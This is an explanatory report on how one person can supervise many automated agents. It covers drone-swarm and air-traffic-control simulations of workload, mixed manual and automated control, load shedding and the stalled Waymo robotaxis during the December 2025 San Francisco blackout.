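| Workload rating out of 100 | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

Handing one task to the computer clearly left people with more attention for their other tasks. The extra gain from adaptive help is harder to explain. The computer took over in 60 of the 64 adaptive missions, so nearly everyone got the same help as in the fixed condition, at the same moment and with the same announcement. The difference in how many map changes people noticed was statistically significant, but something other than adaptation may have caused it.

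Four map changes are also too few to judge a person by. Someone who notices 60% of changes on average would fail this test about 18% of the time, and someone who notices only 30% would pass it about 35% of the time.

Two and a half minutes would also be a long time to wait for automated help during a burst of failures. Parasuraman and colleagues list other possible triggers, including physiological signs of strain and critical events. A system could, for example, take over routine tasks as soon as three drones stopped within a minute. This would be faster than measuring the supervisor's attention, but it would work only for events the designers had anticipated, and it would take over even when the supervisor was coping well.

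### When the group suddenly grows

If a supervisor has to concentrate on one failing drone, colleagues may take over the rest. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) tested how people react when the number of drones changes abruptly. They recruited 34 people online and showed them seven-second clips of between 4 and 24 drones crossing a map. In each clip, one drone vanished. Participants had to say which of four colours it had been and then rate their workload.

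Adding or removing two or four drones between clips made little difference to accuracy. Adding eight or more made people less accurate than when the number had stayed the same, while removing that many made them more accurate.

Workload ratings followed a different pattern. After a small decrease in the number of drones, people tended to rate their workload higher than if they had been watching the smaller group all along, and after a small increase they tended to rate it lower than if they had started with the larger group. A supervisor whose group has just returned to its normal size may therefore still feel some of the strain of supervising a larger group.

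These after-effects faded with larger jumps, which Hunt and colleagues attribute to a shock that resets the person's state of mind. That explanation is doubtful. They had predicted that larger jumps would move workload further from its usual level, but the ratings moved less. The results for larger jumps also come from fewer pairs of group sizes, so a real after-effect would be harder to detect.

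In the earlier example of three pilots with five aircraft each, the first emergency added two aircraft to each remaining pilot's group, and the second added six to the last pilot's group. Adding two would be a small change in this experiment, while six lies between the changes that hardly mattered and those that reduced accuracy. But spotting a missing dot is much easier than learning where six unfamiliar aircraft are going, so a handover could cause trouble with smaller increases than the experiment suggests.

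### From two drones to a hundred

Estimates of how many drones one person can run range from two to more than a hundred, largely because the person does different work in each case. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues report that one person might manage two drones with reliable automation while also handling navigation and cameras. They put the limit at five for missions like the one in the MIT study. In another experiment, operators handled up to twelve missiles that flew and navigated by themselves, so the operators only had to manage the overall mission.

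The review describes this work as three nested loops. The innermost keeps the aircraft flying, the next steers it along a route, and the outermost sets the mission's goals. If an inner loop fails, the outer ones fail too, because choosing a target is of little use if the drone can't stay in the air.

Partial degradation can therefore change the job as well as add to it. A supervisor can choose targets for twelve missiles only while the inner loops work. If those loops fail on three missiles, the supervisor may suddenly have to navigate all three, and one person might be able to navigate only two.

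The largest groups of robots were used in field exercises run by the US defence research agency DARPA. In its OFFSET programme (short for OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), teams sent mixed groups of flying and ground robots into mock towns. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* that one person can. They collected data over twelve shifts in the final exercise. An algorithm that relied partly on physiological sensors estimated the commander's workload from five components, including mental effort, speech and hearing.

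The estimate often crossed the overload threshold, but the commanders completed their missions. According to The Engineer's *100-strong swarm of autonomous robots can be controlled by one person*, Adams said that overload lasted "just for a few minutes at a time". Commanders also rated their own workload, but only every ten minutes, so a three-minute peak would have only a 30% chance of coinciding with a rating.

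These peaks could mean that people can tolerate brief overload if they get time to recover, as they did in the calm MIT session. They could also mean that the threshold was too low, or that mission completion is too broad a measure to show what a commander missed during those minutes. Crossing the threshold indicated high estimated workload, not necessarily a drop in performance.

Oregon State University reports that the commanders chose "plays", like a quarterback in American football, and made small adjustments. They could handle a hundred vehicles because they didn't have to drive them. This works well as long as the vehicles can carry out the play, but it is much weaker evidence of how a supervisor would manage if forty vehicles had to be rescued one by one. A swarm of cheap robots can also often finish its job after losing several of them, whereas each stopped robotaxi may have a passenger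 in it.

The commander didn't always work alone, either. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes a team in the same programme that divided the human work into five roles. The commander set objectives and changed the plan, and a separate swarm operator turned the plan into orders. The other roles were swarm health engineer, field operations officer and field support staff. A staffing ratio based on "one person, a hundred robots" would need to include these people too.

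Civilian work with several drones has been harder to study because rules have limited it. US regulations still prohibited one person from operating several aircraft at once when ASSURE (2021), a research alliance on drone safety, examined uses such as parcel delivery and crop monitoring. Much of the evidence therefore comes from military missions, in which operators mostly search for targets, and it may not apply well to a delivery company whose operators spend most of their time waiting.

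### Spare time and boredom

In the calm MIT session, people had enough quiet time between changes to recover before they lost much. This is a good reason to give supervisors fewer drones than they can handle, although long quiet periods also cause problems.

Wohleber and colleagues had 131 psychology students supervise four simulated drones for two hours. The drones planned their own routes, and a task came up only about twice a minute. In the harder task, the students had to check whether the computer had correctly told enemy tanks from friendly ones. Its recommendations were right 60% of the time for about half the students and 87% of the time for the others.

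With the less reliable computer, accuracy on the tank task was fairly steady for 45 minutes, fell over the next hour and recovered in the last 15 minutes. With the more reliable one, the drop was smaller and shorter. Students in both groups also left more images unexamined after the first 45 minutes. They felt much less engaged by the end, although they rated their workload at only 36 out of 100.

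The late recovery suggests that the students could still do the task but had lost the will to concentrate. They could see on the map that the drones were nearing the end of their routes, which may have encouraged a final effort. An emergency might rouse a bored supervisor in the same way, or the supervisor might take several minutes to notice it. The experiment never followed the quiet period with a burst of failures, so its results don't show which would happen.

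Students also accepted fewer of the computer's recommendations on the tank task as time went on, even when 87% of the recommendations were right. Wohleber and colleagues suggest that judging the recommendations had become extra work, so tired people ignored them. A supervisor who has stopped reading the recommendations by the second hour may get little benefit from them when ten drones fail at once.

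Two tasks a minute is also busy compared with some real jobs. A supervisor of twenty drones that each need help once every 20 minutes gets about one request a minute. If the drones improve so that each needs help only once a day, the supervisor gets fewer than one request an hour. Adding more drones would relieve the boredom but leave less spare time to handle a shared failure. It might be better to give the supervisor other work that they can drop immediately. Hunt and colleagues cite an earlier study of drone control in which people performed better when their workload varied than when it stayed constant.

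### A sudden fall or a steady decline

None of these experiments settles whether supervisors hit a workload cliff. The MIT study compared only two levels of demand, too few to distinguish a cliff from a gradual decline. Its case histories look more like a cliff, because operators who had been coping suddenly lost control of several drones. The maze experiments look more gradual, since scores levelled off as the group grew. NASA's remote pilots made their radio calls just as quickly with twelve aircraft as with four.

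Averages can also hide sudden drops in individual performance. Suppose twelve operators each score 90 points up to a personal limit on the number of events, and 40 points beyond it. If each extra event pushes one more operator past their limit, the average falls by about four points per event. A graph of the average would show a steady decline from 90 to 40, even though each operator's score fell all at once. A company that used this graph to set group sizes would expect a mild loss of performance on a bad day, but some of its supervisors could break down completely.

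To find out, researchers would have to test the same people with bursts of different sizes and keep measuring until the queue had cleared. The MIT sessions came closest, but new changes arrived about every three minutes, so people who fell behind had little chance to show whether they could catch up.

Professionals would probably have done better than the participants in these experiments. The MIT operators had at most a few hours of practice, and Mitchell and colleagues expected more training to reduce the time lost to unnoticed problems. The drones in that study also flew unrealistically fast so that a mission would fit into half an hour, although the tasks were simpler than in real operations.

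Other features of laboratory tests probably make people look better prepared than they would be at work. Someone in a 30-minute test knows that something will go wrong soon, has just practised the right responses and has nothing else to think about. The MIT operators had rehearsed every type of change before the test began. A supervisor on an ordinary night shift may not have dealt with a shared failure for months, if ever, and may face one that nobody has practised.

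## Simulations of en-route air traffic control with mixed automation

Air traffic control simulations often test working controllers, who direct many aircraft at once every day, whereas most of the drone experiments tested students or people with a few hours of practice. An en-route controller manages a sector, a block of airspace where aircraft climb, cruise and descend between airports. The controller must keep any two aircraft at least five nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. Two aircraft on course to come closer than that are in conflict, and the controller tells one of the pilots to turn, climb or descend.

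Control centres often cap the number of aircraft per sector to avoid overloading controllers, according to *Human-machine collaboration in en-route operations*, a report from the European research project SafeTeam. The Maastricht centre controls the upper airspace over Belgium, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and part of Germany. When it runs the whole Brussels area as one sector, for example at night, a controller may handle 20 aircraft for long periods and 24 at a peak, as de Rooij (2025) reports in *Human-Automation Flight Allocation in Shared Air Traffic Control*. In busier hours the centre splits the area into four or five sectors, which takes more controllers and more coordination between them.

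### Traffic that one person could not handle alone

With automated separation, a sector could hold two or three times as many aircraft as a controller can manage by hand. A computer on the ground would find conflicts, work out new routes and send them straight to the aircraft by data link, leaving the controller to deal with the exceptions. If the computer failed, the controller would be responsible for all of those aircraft.

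Conflicts also increase faster than traffic, because the number of pairs of aircraft that could meet rises roughly with the square of the number of aircraft. Tripling the traffic therefore produces about nine times as many conflicts.

The load would ease gradually as aircraft left the sector. Suppose a sector holds 60 aircraft, each takes 15 minutes to cross it, and a controller can handle 20 by hand. If the computer fails and no more aircraft enter, the number takes ten minutes to fall to 20. In that time the sector produces over four times as many conflicts as a sector holding 20 would. This assumes that the neighbouring sectors take every departing aircraft and send none back, but they would have the same problem if they depended on the same computer.

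When one ground computer directs dozens of aircraft, its failure could affect all of them at once. In a smaller failure, a single aircraft might lose its data link. A controller then needs to direct it by radio while the others stay automated, so the sector is in mixed-mode operation.

### Watching instead of controlling

Controllers who only watch traffic may be slower to notice a conflict. Ulla Metzger and Raja Parasuraman tested this in 2001 with 14 certified controllers. In one condition, the controllers directed the aircraft. In the other, pilots were responsible for keeping their aircraft apart, and the controllers only reported the conflicts they saw. *Active Control versus Passive Monitoring in Air Traffic Control*, a summary of the experiment, gives results for moderate traffic (about 11 aircraft) and heavy traffic (about 17).

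With moderate traffic, controllers noticed conflicts as quickly when they were only watching as when they were in control. With heavy traffic, they noticed them almost two minutes later when only watching. In that time, two airliners flying towards each other together cover about 30 nautical miles, six times the minimum distance that should separate them.

Ratings and objective measures of the controllers' workload were about the same whether they were watching traffic or directing it, perhaps because directing traffic adds work but also makes the traffic easier to follow. A centre that used workload to decide whether its controllers were ready to step in could therefore miss this delay.

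The controllers missed about 15% of potential conflicts in moderate traffic and 65% in heavy traffic, with no significant difference between watching and controlling traffic. Adding six aircraft therefore increased missed conflicts far more than changing the controllers' role did, although two traffic levels are too few to show whether performance fell suddenly or gradually. The controllers were also new to airspace without fixed routes, and they were watching pilots make decisions, which may differ from watching a computer.

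A tool that finds conflicts could make up for slow detection as long as it works. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) gave experienced controllers such a tool in two experiments, reported in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*. The controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload when the tool was reliable, but when it was imperfect, they detected one particular conflict better without it. This fits the drone experiments in which people checked less for themselves when they trusted an alarm to sound.

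Controllers need time to take aircraft back from automation because they have to learn what each one is doing. In one of de Rooij's experiments, ten Maastricht controllers looked for conflicts on still pictures of traffic, and then one or two automated aircraft they had not seen before appeared. The time they needed depended mainly on how many aircraft were new to them, not on how many were in the sector. A controller who has been following five automated flights should therefore be able to take them over faster than one who has ignored them.

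In the 2001 experiment, controllers correctly recalled about 17% of altitudes after directing the traffic and 6% after watching it, a difference that was only marginally significant. Even active controllers seem to rely on the screen for such details, so a failure that also disabled the display would be much worse than one that only stopped the computer from resolving conflicts.

*Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer* uses a scenario with eight minutes each of extensive automation, the tools controllers have today, and malfunctioning automation. More than fifteen aircraft are in the sector throughout, and up to three conflicts need solving at once. Keeping traffic steady makes it easier to see how the automation affects the controller. Testing tripled capacity would need a different design, in which traffic stays at a level that would be possible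 only with the automation.

NASA's Ames Research Center has studied how to divide the work at such levels. *A Controller-in-the-Loop Simulation* (Homola, Prevot and colleagues, 2010) tested automated separation directed from the ground. *Allocation of Functions in a Far-Term Air Traffic Control Environment* (Homola, Martin and colleagues) used long periods of heavy traffic, with storms to avoid and schedules to meet. The computer's tasks included detecting conflicts and resolving strategic ones, which are still some way ahead.

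Storms are a useful test because they add work even if all the equipment keeps running. If a storm closes a third of a sector and the same aircraft have to fit into the rest, conflicts increase by about half. A controller who has to take over some of the aircraft at that point handles them in harder conditions than the computer did a few minutes earlier.

### A few hand-controlled aircraft, many mixed conflicts

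A controller in the session run by Dekker and Woods feared that taking over only some of the aircraft might bring them into conflict with the rest. Counting pairs shows that the worry was reasonable. Suppose a sector has $n$ aircraft, any two are equally likely to conflict, and $m$ of them are under hand control. If the computer resolves only conflicts between two automated aircraft, the controller must resolve this share of all conflicts:

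$$1 - \frac{(n-m)(n-m-1)}{n(n-1)}.$$

For a sector of 60 aircraft, that gives:

| Hand-controlled aircraft | Share of traffic | Conflicts left to the controller | Conflicts between a hand-controlled and an automated aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 10% | 10% |
| 15 | 25% | 44% | 38% |
| 30 | 50% | 75% | 51% |
| 45 | 75% | 94% | 38% |

Automating half the traffic thus removes only a quarter of the controller's conflicts. If three of 60 automated aircraft lose their data links, the controller suddenly has to resolve a tenth of all conflicts, nearly all of them with aircraft the controller had not been directing.

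The result depends heavily on who has to resolve conflicts between a hand-controlled and an automated aircraft. If the computer always moved its own aircraft out of the way, the controller in the first row would have to resolve only 0.2% of all conflicts. With half the traffic automated, the controller would have to resolve 25% instead of 75%.

### NASA's test with up to 45 automated aircraft

Kopardekar, Smith and colleagues tested mixed automation in *Feasibility of Mixed Equipage Operations in the Same Airspace*. Four people with an average of 20 years in air traffic control, two of them operations supervisors, ran simulated sectors in the American Midwest. A computer directed the aircraft that had a data link, and the participants directed the rest by radio. The number of aircraft directed by radio rose from about five to 20 over 45 minutes, while the number of automated aircraft stayed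 at 0, 15, 30 or 45 in each run. Fifteen aircraft was roughly the most that one controller could manage in these sectors at the time.

The computer detected mixed conflicts, but the participants had to resolve them, if possible by moving the hand-controlled aircraft. One sector had mostly level traffic, and the other had more aircraft climbing and descending.

| | No automated aircraft | 15 | 30 | 45 |
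|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicts for the controller, mostly level sector | 11 | 24 | 33 | 41 |
| Conflicts for the controller, more complex sector | 7 | 21 | 33 | 52 |
| Aircraft pairs that came too close, average of both sectors | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Hand-controlled aircraft that participants thought safe | 17 | 15–16 | 11–13 | 9–10 |

Hand-controlled aircraft often conflicted with automated ones. The planned number of hand-controlled aircraft was the same in every column, but adding 45 automated aircraft gave participants about four times as many conflicts in one sector and seven times as many in the other. If every pair of aircraft were equally likely to conflict, 45 automated aircraft would produce about seven mixed conflicts for each conflict between two hand-controlled aircraft. The simulation's ratio was three to one in the mostly level sector and six to one in the complex one,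 probably because routes and altitudes kept some aircraft apart.

Mixing automated and hand-controlled aircraft still allowed much more traffic. Participants and the colleagues assigned to watch their workload thought one person could safely handle about 17 aircraft with no automated traffic, or about ten hand-controlled aircraft alongside 45 automated ones, 55 in total. By this estimate, controlling one fewer aircraft by hand made room for about six automated ones.

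A controller with 45 automated and ten hand-controlled aircraft is already at the safe limit. If three of the automated aircraft lose their data links, the controller must direct 13 by hand, three more than is safe. To leave room for such a failure, the centre would have to admit fewer hand-controlled aircraft.

Participants thought they could safely watch only three aircraft at once if those aircraft were climbing, descending or away from their planned route, because the computer could not reliably predict conflicts involving them. Kopardekar and colleagues conclude that 12 hand-controlled aircraft among 45 automated ones might be manageable if all 12 keep to their routes, but that the sector could become uncontrollable if three of them do not.

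### A limit that errors do not show

With 15 automated aircraft, an average of 0.4 pairs per run came too close. Doubling the automated traffic to 30 made little difference if judged by these errors alone, since the average rose only to 0.5, but the errors tripled with 45 automated aircraft.

The controllers had changed how they worked well before that. With 15 automated aircraft, they mostly resolved conflicts their own way and asked the computer for help with the hard ones. With 30, they used the computer's solutions for all kinds of conflict, explaining that they had fewer options and too little time to look for the best one. In the hard cases with 15 automated aircraft, they moved the automated aircraft at least about a third of the time, but with 30 they usually accepted the computer's solutions, which favored moving the hand-controlled one.

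The participants also began to refuse traffic. Engineers call it load shedding when a supervisor's workload is reduced by stopping or refusing some agents. A member of the research team sat with each participant and turned away hand-controlled aircraft when the workload became too high. Nobody turned any away when there was no automated traffic. With 15 automated aircraft, only one participant refused any in the mostly level sector. With 30 or 45, all four participants had to refuse some. In the complex sector with 45, they turned away nearly ten per run, in some cases starting after 22 minutes.

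The error counts therefore come from controllers whom the researchers were already protecting from part of the demand. Without the refusals, errors would probably have risen sooner. A control centre could watch for such changes of method, for instance by tracking how often controllers accept the computer's first solution. This signal would be imperfect, since controllers may also accept more solutions after learning that they are good.

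These results come from only four participants. The paper is also inconsistent about the condition with 15 automated aircraft, which it describes in one place as having no separation losses. The change between 30 and 45 automated aircraft is larger and appears in both sectors.

There was also some evidence of a workload cliff. Traffic grew at a steady rate, but in the mostly level sector workload ratings rose gradually for about 30 minutes and then climbed quickly until the sector became unworkable. In the complex sector, ratings rose more evenly. These are averages, so they may hide sharper changes for individual controllers.

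### How resolving conflicts can create work

Controllers prefer to resolve conflicts by changing an aircraft's altitude, which takes one instruction. In crowded airspace the nearby altitudes fill up, and controllers have to turn aircraft off their routes instead. A turn takes two radio instructions, one to leave the route and another to return to it. Between the two, the controller has to watch the aircraft because the computer cannot predict its path well.

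In the complex sector, the share of conflicts resolved by sideways turns rose from 7% with no automated aircraft to 27% with 45. If each conflict took one manoeuvre, turns rose from one every two runs to about 14 per run. If each turn then kept an aircraft off its route for five minutes, an average of 1.6 aircraft would be off their routes at any moment. About a fifth of the traffic in this sector was climbing or descending, so perhaps two of ten hand-controlled aircraft would also need watching. The total of about 3.6 is more than the three aircraft that participants thought they could watch.

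This kind of feedback can keep a group stuck with a large backlog, because each resolved conflict leaves an aircraft that needs more attention than before. Kopardekar and colleagues propose replacing the two instructions with a complete route sent to both the aircraft and the ground computer. The computer could then keep predicting conflicts during the turn, which would remove much of the extra watching.

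It is still unknown whether the mix was stable, because traffic in the simulation kept growing until the run ended or the researchers restricted it. To test recovery, researchers would have to let demand fall again and measure how long the controller took to catch up.

### Share or arrangement

Earlier simulations reached opposite conclusions about whether automated aircraft add to a controller's workload. Kopardekar and colleagues describe a 2000 study by Corker and others in which some aircraft chose their own routes but controllers remained responsible for keeping them apart. Workload was highest when 80% of the aircraft did so, because trying to guess what those aircraft would do overwhelmed the controllers.

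In a 2005 simulation reported by Doble and others, self-directed aircraft had to avoid the controlled ones, and controllers were not responsible for the self-directed aircraft. The peak number of self-directed aircraft in a sector more than tripled, from 8 to 28 for example, with little or no effect on workload. The two studies differ in other ways, but the rule for mixed conflicts is the obvious explanation for their different results, and the pair count supports it.

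An even split may itself cause difficulty. In a study of ocean traffic by Forest and Hansman, controllers reported the most difficulty when half the aircraft had the newer equipment. That is also when pairs with one aircraft of each kind are most common. However, the equipment in their study affected how often controllers received position reports and how far apart aircraft had to be, and controllers did not share the traffic with a computer.

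De Rooij tested the arrangement directly with two schemes for dividing traffic, each giving controllers about the same share. Fourteen Maastricht controllers ran the Brussels area for 25 minutes under each scheme, with 25 to 35 aircraft, about half of them automated. They could not reassign flights. The simpler scheme divided flights by traffic flow, so that those with a long climb, for example, went to the controller. The other used a fast simulation to predict which pairs of flights would come near each other and tried to assign both flights in a pair to the controller or both to the computer.

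Under both schemes, controllers used a measuring tool about 18 times in the first 20 minutes to check how close two aircraft would come. They mostly checked mixed pairs under the flow-based scheme. With the interaction-based scheme, they checked significantly more pairs in which both aircraft were their own, and fewer mixed ones. Eye tracking showed that they also focused more on their own flights.

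The two schemes differed most clearly in emergency alerts, which sounded when two aircraft were within two minutes of coming too close. Eight of the 14 controllers got an alert with the flow-based scheme, and none did with the other. The main cause was that the computer repeatedly brought flights down towards Amsterdam later than controllers would have, and they crossed the path of a westbound aircraft that the controller was directing manually. An agreement between control centres requires those flights to be at the lower altitude ten miles before the boundary, but the program had them reach it at the boundary. The other six controllers steered aircraft around the area early enough to avoid the alert.

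A missing local rule thus affected every flight in that stream, a small example of a common cause. The interaction-based scheme left the rule missing but avoided the consequences by giving the controller both sides of the crossing. This works only for interactions that the simulation can predict.

The effect on workload is less clear. Ratings differed significantly only in the last five minutes, when controllers had 63% of the flights under the flow-based scheme and 46% under the interaction-based scheme. Even then, the difference came entirely from controllers who had started with the flow-based scheme. Controllers also gave more altitude instructions with the interaction-based scheme, an average of 41 compared with 33. Nine of the 14 still preferred it, two preferred the flow-based scheme and three had no preference. Perhaps controllers find it easier to give familiar instructions to their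 own aircraft than to work around aircraft they do not control.

One controller complained that "my green flights were often ignored by the computer" (green marked hand-controlled flights). Others wanted to be able to prompt the computer to start a descent early instead of having to move an aircraft of their own. De Rooij recommends letting the computer resolve a mixed conflict when its own aircraft can easily avoid it, and letting controllers ask it to do so in other cases.

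It seems fairly predictable which flights are easy enough to automate. When 15 controllers rated the complexity of 36 flights, they disagreed on many but reliably identified the easiest and the hardest. A flight's complexity depended mainly on the other aircraft it might meet, so a simple flight can become more complex without changing course if a nearby aircraft loses its data link and needs manual control. Verkade (2026) has continued this work at Delft in *Developing a complexity-based flight allocator*, but an allocation would need revising as soon as a failure happened.

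### Flights that controllers took back

In an earlier experiment by de Rooij, six Maastricht controllers could assign flights to a computer and take them back whenever they liked. Over 90 minutes, with 15 to 30 aircraft in the airspace at a time, they kept flights under manual control for 23% of the total flight time but gave 51% of all instructions. Per minute of flight, a manually controlled aircraft received about 3.5 times as many instructions as an automated one. This may be why workload ratings showed no clear relation to the share of automated flights.

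About 45% of flights passed between the computer and the controller at least once, and 43% of those spent less than a minute with the controller. Often the controller took a flight, gave it a more direct route and handed it back, because the computer could not give direct routes. Few of these takeovers were necessary for safety, but they shortened journeys. Most of them would not happen if the computer could give direct routes, and controllers said they would have delegated more flights to it if it could.

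Several controllers also took flights back shortly before a descent because the computer did not show when the descent would begin, and they wanted to avoid surprises. One controller handled almost no flights by hand for about an hour, then took over a substantial number and called this a test of the automation. De Rooij suspects the controller was bored. Such takeovers did no harm in light traffic, but in a crowded sector each one would turn some of the computer's conflicts into mixed conflicts, which the controller would then have to resolve.

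Controllers took back more flights than safety required, mostly for a minute at a time and for understandable reasons. In the second experiment, they could not take flights back, so it can't show whether a more capable computer would have changed this.

The opposite error also occurred. All six controllers said they paid less attention to automated flights, even though they knew they were still responsible for them. One was surprised by an emergency alert for a conflict between an automated flight and a hand-controlled one, and said the automated flight had come out of "a sea of blue aircraft" (automated flights were shown in blue). This was the only such alert in the experiment, but a controller who has to scan 45 blue aircraft would probably miss more conflicts.

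Single hand-controlled flights were also hard to manage in a largely automated sector, so the controller who had such a sector next to a largely hand-run one began handing flights over to the automation as they crossed into the automated side. This may not be possible after a partial failure, because the aircraft that need hand control are the ones that have lost their connection, and they may be scattered among the others.

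### Losing the automation in stages

The National Academies' *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) recommended that, for uncertain and risky tasks, computers should only suggest what to do, and that designers who automate further should make sure controllers can recover when the automation fails. This would be hard in a sector with three times today's traffic if the only alternative to full automation were full manual control.

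Maastricht's planned system, ARGOS, has intermediate levels of automation. At the third level, the computer controls every flight but alerts the controller when one is outside its "comfort zone". The controller can keep watching or take over that flight. Taking over drops the system to the second level, where the computer controls the flights assigned to it and the controller directs the rest. At the fourth level, the computer controls everything and the controller has no role, so if the system failed, no trained person would be ready to take over unless the centre kept one for the purpose.

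Handing flights back to the controller one at a time works when problems arise separately. If a storm puts fifteen flights outside the automation's comfort zone within a minute, the controller gets fifteen unfamiliar aircraft at once. In a sector of 60, 44% of aircraft pairs include at least one of those fifteen, so the controller would have to handle about 44% of the conflicts. The system would need to start refusing traffic before the alerts arrive. Kopardekar and colleagues suggest basing admission on the number of hand-controlled aircraft, the overall density, and how many aircraft are or soon will be off their planned routes. A centre could tighten all three limits when storms are forecast.

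Newer AI controllers have not yet been tested this way. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes Agent Mallard, a program that plans routes in several layers and resolves conflicts, and reports preliminary expert reviews and initial testing. Its designers also want people to be able to follow its reasoning. This could help a controller who suddenly has to take over, but only if the plan stays on display when the program stops. A controller who can see that an aircraft will turn in three minutes to avoid another does not have to work out why.

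Routes planned before the computer fails can give the controller time to take over. In the sector of 60 aircraft that take 15 minutes to cross, suppose the computer fails just after sending each aircraft a route that is free of conflicts for the next eight minutes. If no more aircraft enter, only 28 are left when the first conflicts can occur. Over the first ten minutes, the controller faces about a fifteenth as many conflicts as there would be without the conflict-free routes. The controller can also use the eight minutes to learn what the remaining aircraft are doing.

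The calculation assumes that every aircraft follows its route. Wind, storms and uncertain climb rates would make some conflicts occur sooner, and a route that stays clear for longer may be harder to find in crowded airspace. The result also depends on how quickly neighbouring sectors send aircraft. If they kept to the rate a manually controlled sector normally accepts, there would still be 39 aircraft in the sector after eight minutes, and the number would take 15 minutes to fall to 20.

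## Robotaxi fleets that stopped together

Robotaxis in the same fleet have failed together in real traffic, with passengers on board and no researcher to limit demand, but the companies hold most of the measurements. The best-documented case is the San Francisco blackout of 20 December 2025, because state regulators and city officials pressed Waymo to explain publicly what happened.

### The blackout hour by hour

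Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross. Sometimes a car also sends a remote assistant a request to confirm that it is safe to go, then waits until someone answers. In a January filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, Waymo (2026) wrote that the answer usually comes promptly.

Some signals were already out at noon. At 2:18 pm, according to SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), dispatchers sent firefighters to the burning substation behind the outage, which cut power to nearly a third of the city. The first crew found a Waymo car blocking traffic and had to move it so that other units could get in. The first complaint to the city's 311 line, about a Waymo car that had stopped at a dark signal, came at around half past two, according to Mondros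 and Harrison-Caldwell (2025), in *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout?*

According to Waymo, its cars had no notable trouble with dark traffic signals in those first hours. The company began calling some cars back at about 3 pm, but only because the facilities where they park had lost power.

At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose well above their usual level and the answers came more slowly. Some cars waited at dark junctions, which made bad traffic worse. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 and started parking its cars or calling them back. Mayor Daniel Lurie said he had phoned one of the company's chief executives that day to ask Waymo to remove the cars immediately, so the decision may not have been entirely Waymo's own.

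SFMTA, the city's transport agency, counted 42 reports of incidents with driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the Saturday before. The largest number came between 6 and 8 pm, after the suspension of new trips. Ending new trips still leaves hundreds of cars on the streets, and an empty car returning to a depot has to cross the same dark junctions as one with a passenger. Some reports may also have come late, since a person stuck behind a robotaxi at 5:45 might not call the city until after six.

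### Why 1,593 stoppages are not 1,593 cars

Waymo reported that 829 of its cars spent some time in the outage area between noon and 11 pm. Together they had 1,593 stoppages, which the regulator defines as two minutes or more in which a car cannot go on without outside help. The city repeated these figures in its February filing.

Some later accounts reported the number of stoppages as the number of cars. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) described "more than 1,500 confused robotaxis", and the county's transportation authority, SFCTA, also wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled. The number of cars that stalled cannot be higher than 829. That makes an average of 1.9 stoppages per car, so some cars must have stopped more than once, as The Voice of San Francisco pointed out.

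Waymo says the 1,593 stops may include some that dark signals did not cause, such as stops for heavy traffic, erratic drivers and ordinary waits behind another stationary vehicle. It says it cannot be sure that a car needed help without an expert review of each stop. The San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance (2026), whose members compete with Waymo, objects that the definition leaves out shorter stops, which can cause a long tailback when the signals are out.

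Waymo treats its routine stoppage data as confidential, so the number of stoppages during the blackout can't be compared with the number on an ordinary Saturday. The city's incident reports, which are a better guide to the change, rose sevenfold, and the city thinks its staff recorded far fewer incidents than occurred.

Over 96% of the stoppages ended with the car driving on by itself. In the rest, someone had to fetch the car. KQED reports 62 such retrievals and SFCTA reports 63, including cars that had parked out of the way of traffic. The 96% figure doesn't account for how long the stops lasted, so it would include a car that blocked a junction for 40 minutes and then drove off.

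Reports also differ on how many cars the emergency services moved. Waymo knows of two. The city's filing lists at least four incidents in which first responders recorded relocating a car, and Mary Ellen Carroll, the head of the city's emergency management department, told a hearing in March 2026 that city crews had moved many. The two sides may be counting different things. Waymo's figure covers cars that responders disengaged and moved by hand, but a firefighter can also move a car by waving it forward or by asking the company's staff, through the car's speaker, to reposition it. "At least four" is probably the safer number, because responders have little reason to record every car they move during an emergency.

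### Dispatchers on hold

The city's 911 dispatchers also had to wait for Waymo's staff. Between about 3 and 8 pm, on a day when they received around 40% more calls than usual, they phoned Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times. These calls took two hours and 36 minutes in total, most of it on hold. One dispatcher stayed on the line for 53 minutes. If that was a single call, the waits were very uneven, because the other 30 calls averaged less than three and a half minutes.

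The worst delay on record was to an ambulance that set out at 5:14 pm and arrived 40 minutes late after a disabled Waymo car stopped it on the way. City staff called the hotline at 5:28 to ask Waymo to move the car, and again at 5:55 to ask when a field team would get there. Meanwhile, another Waymo car blocked Grant Avenue as fire crews headed to a fire in Chinatown. At 5:32 and 5:37, the city had messaged robotaxi companies to avoid the area. A dispatcher called at 5:43 and was still on hold ten minutes later. Waymo cars also delayed buses. Seven of the 42 reports involved a Waymo car blocking public transport, in one case for 41 minutes.

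These people and the cars were waiting for different kinds of help. According to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), Waymo's remote assistants could not move a stopped car, and only a separate team in the United States could. Faster answers about dark signals would have prevented some blockages but would not have brought a field team to the ambulance any sooner. A fleet in trouble can have separate queues for requests from the cars, emergency dispatchers, passengers and tow trucks, and adding people to one queue may do little for the others.

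Waymo told the March hearing that the surge in requests from cars had also slowed its answers to the hotline. That may be right, but the hotline had been slow before. On 8 June 2025, during another emergency in the city, dispatchers made five calls that took 38 minutes in total, an average of 7.6 minutes each, and got no effective response. Calls during the blackout averaged five minutes. The long holds during the blackout are therefore poor evidence of how overloaded the remote assistants were.

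### What went wrong, according to whom

Waymo blames confirmation rules that it had outgrown. It says it wrote them out of caution when it was first putting cars on the road. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Reporter's Transcript* (2026) records Waymo's lawyer telling regulators that, under the rules, cars tended to ask for confirmation, and that the rules had worked in smaller outages. Unnecessary requests cause little trouble when a few cars meet a dark signal, but on 20 December hundreds of cars were driving through an area full of dark signals. Waymo has since begun telling its cars which districts have lost power, so that they ask less often.

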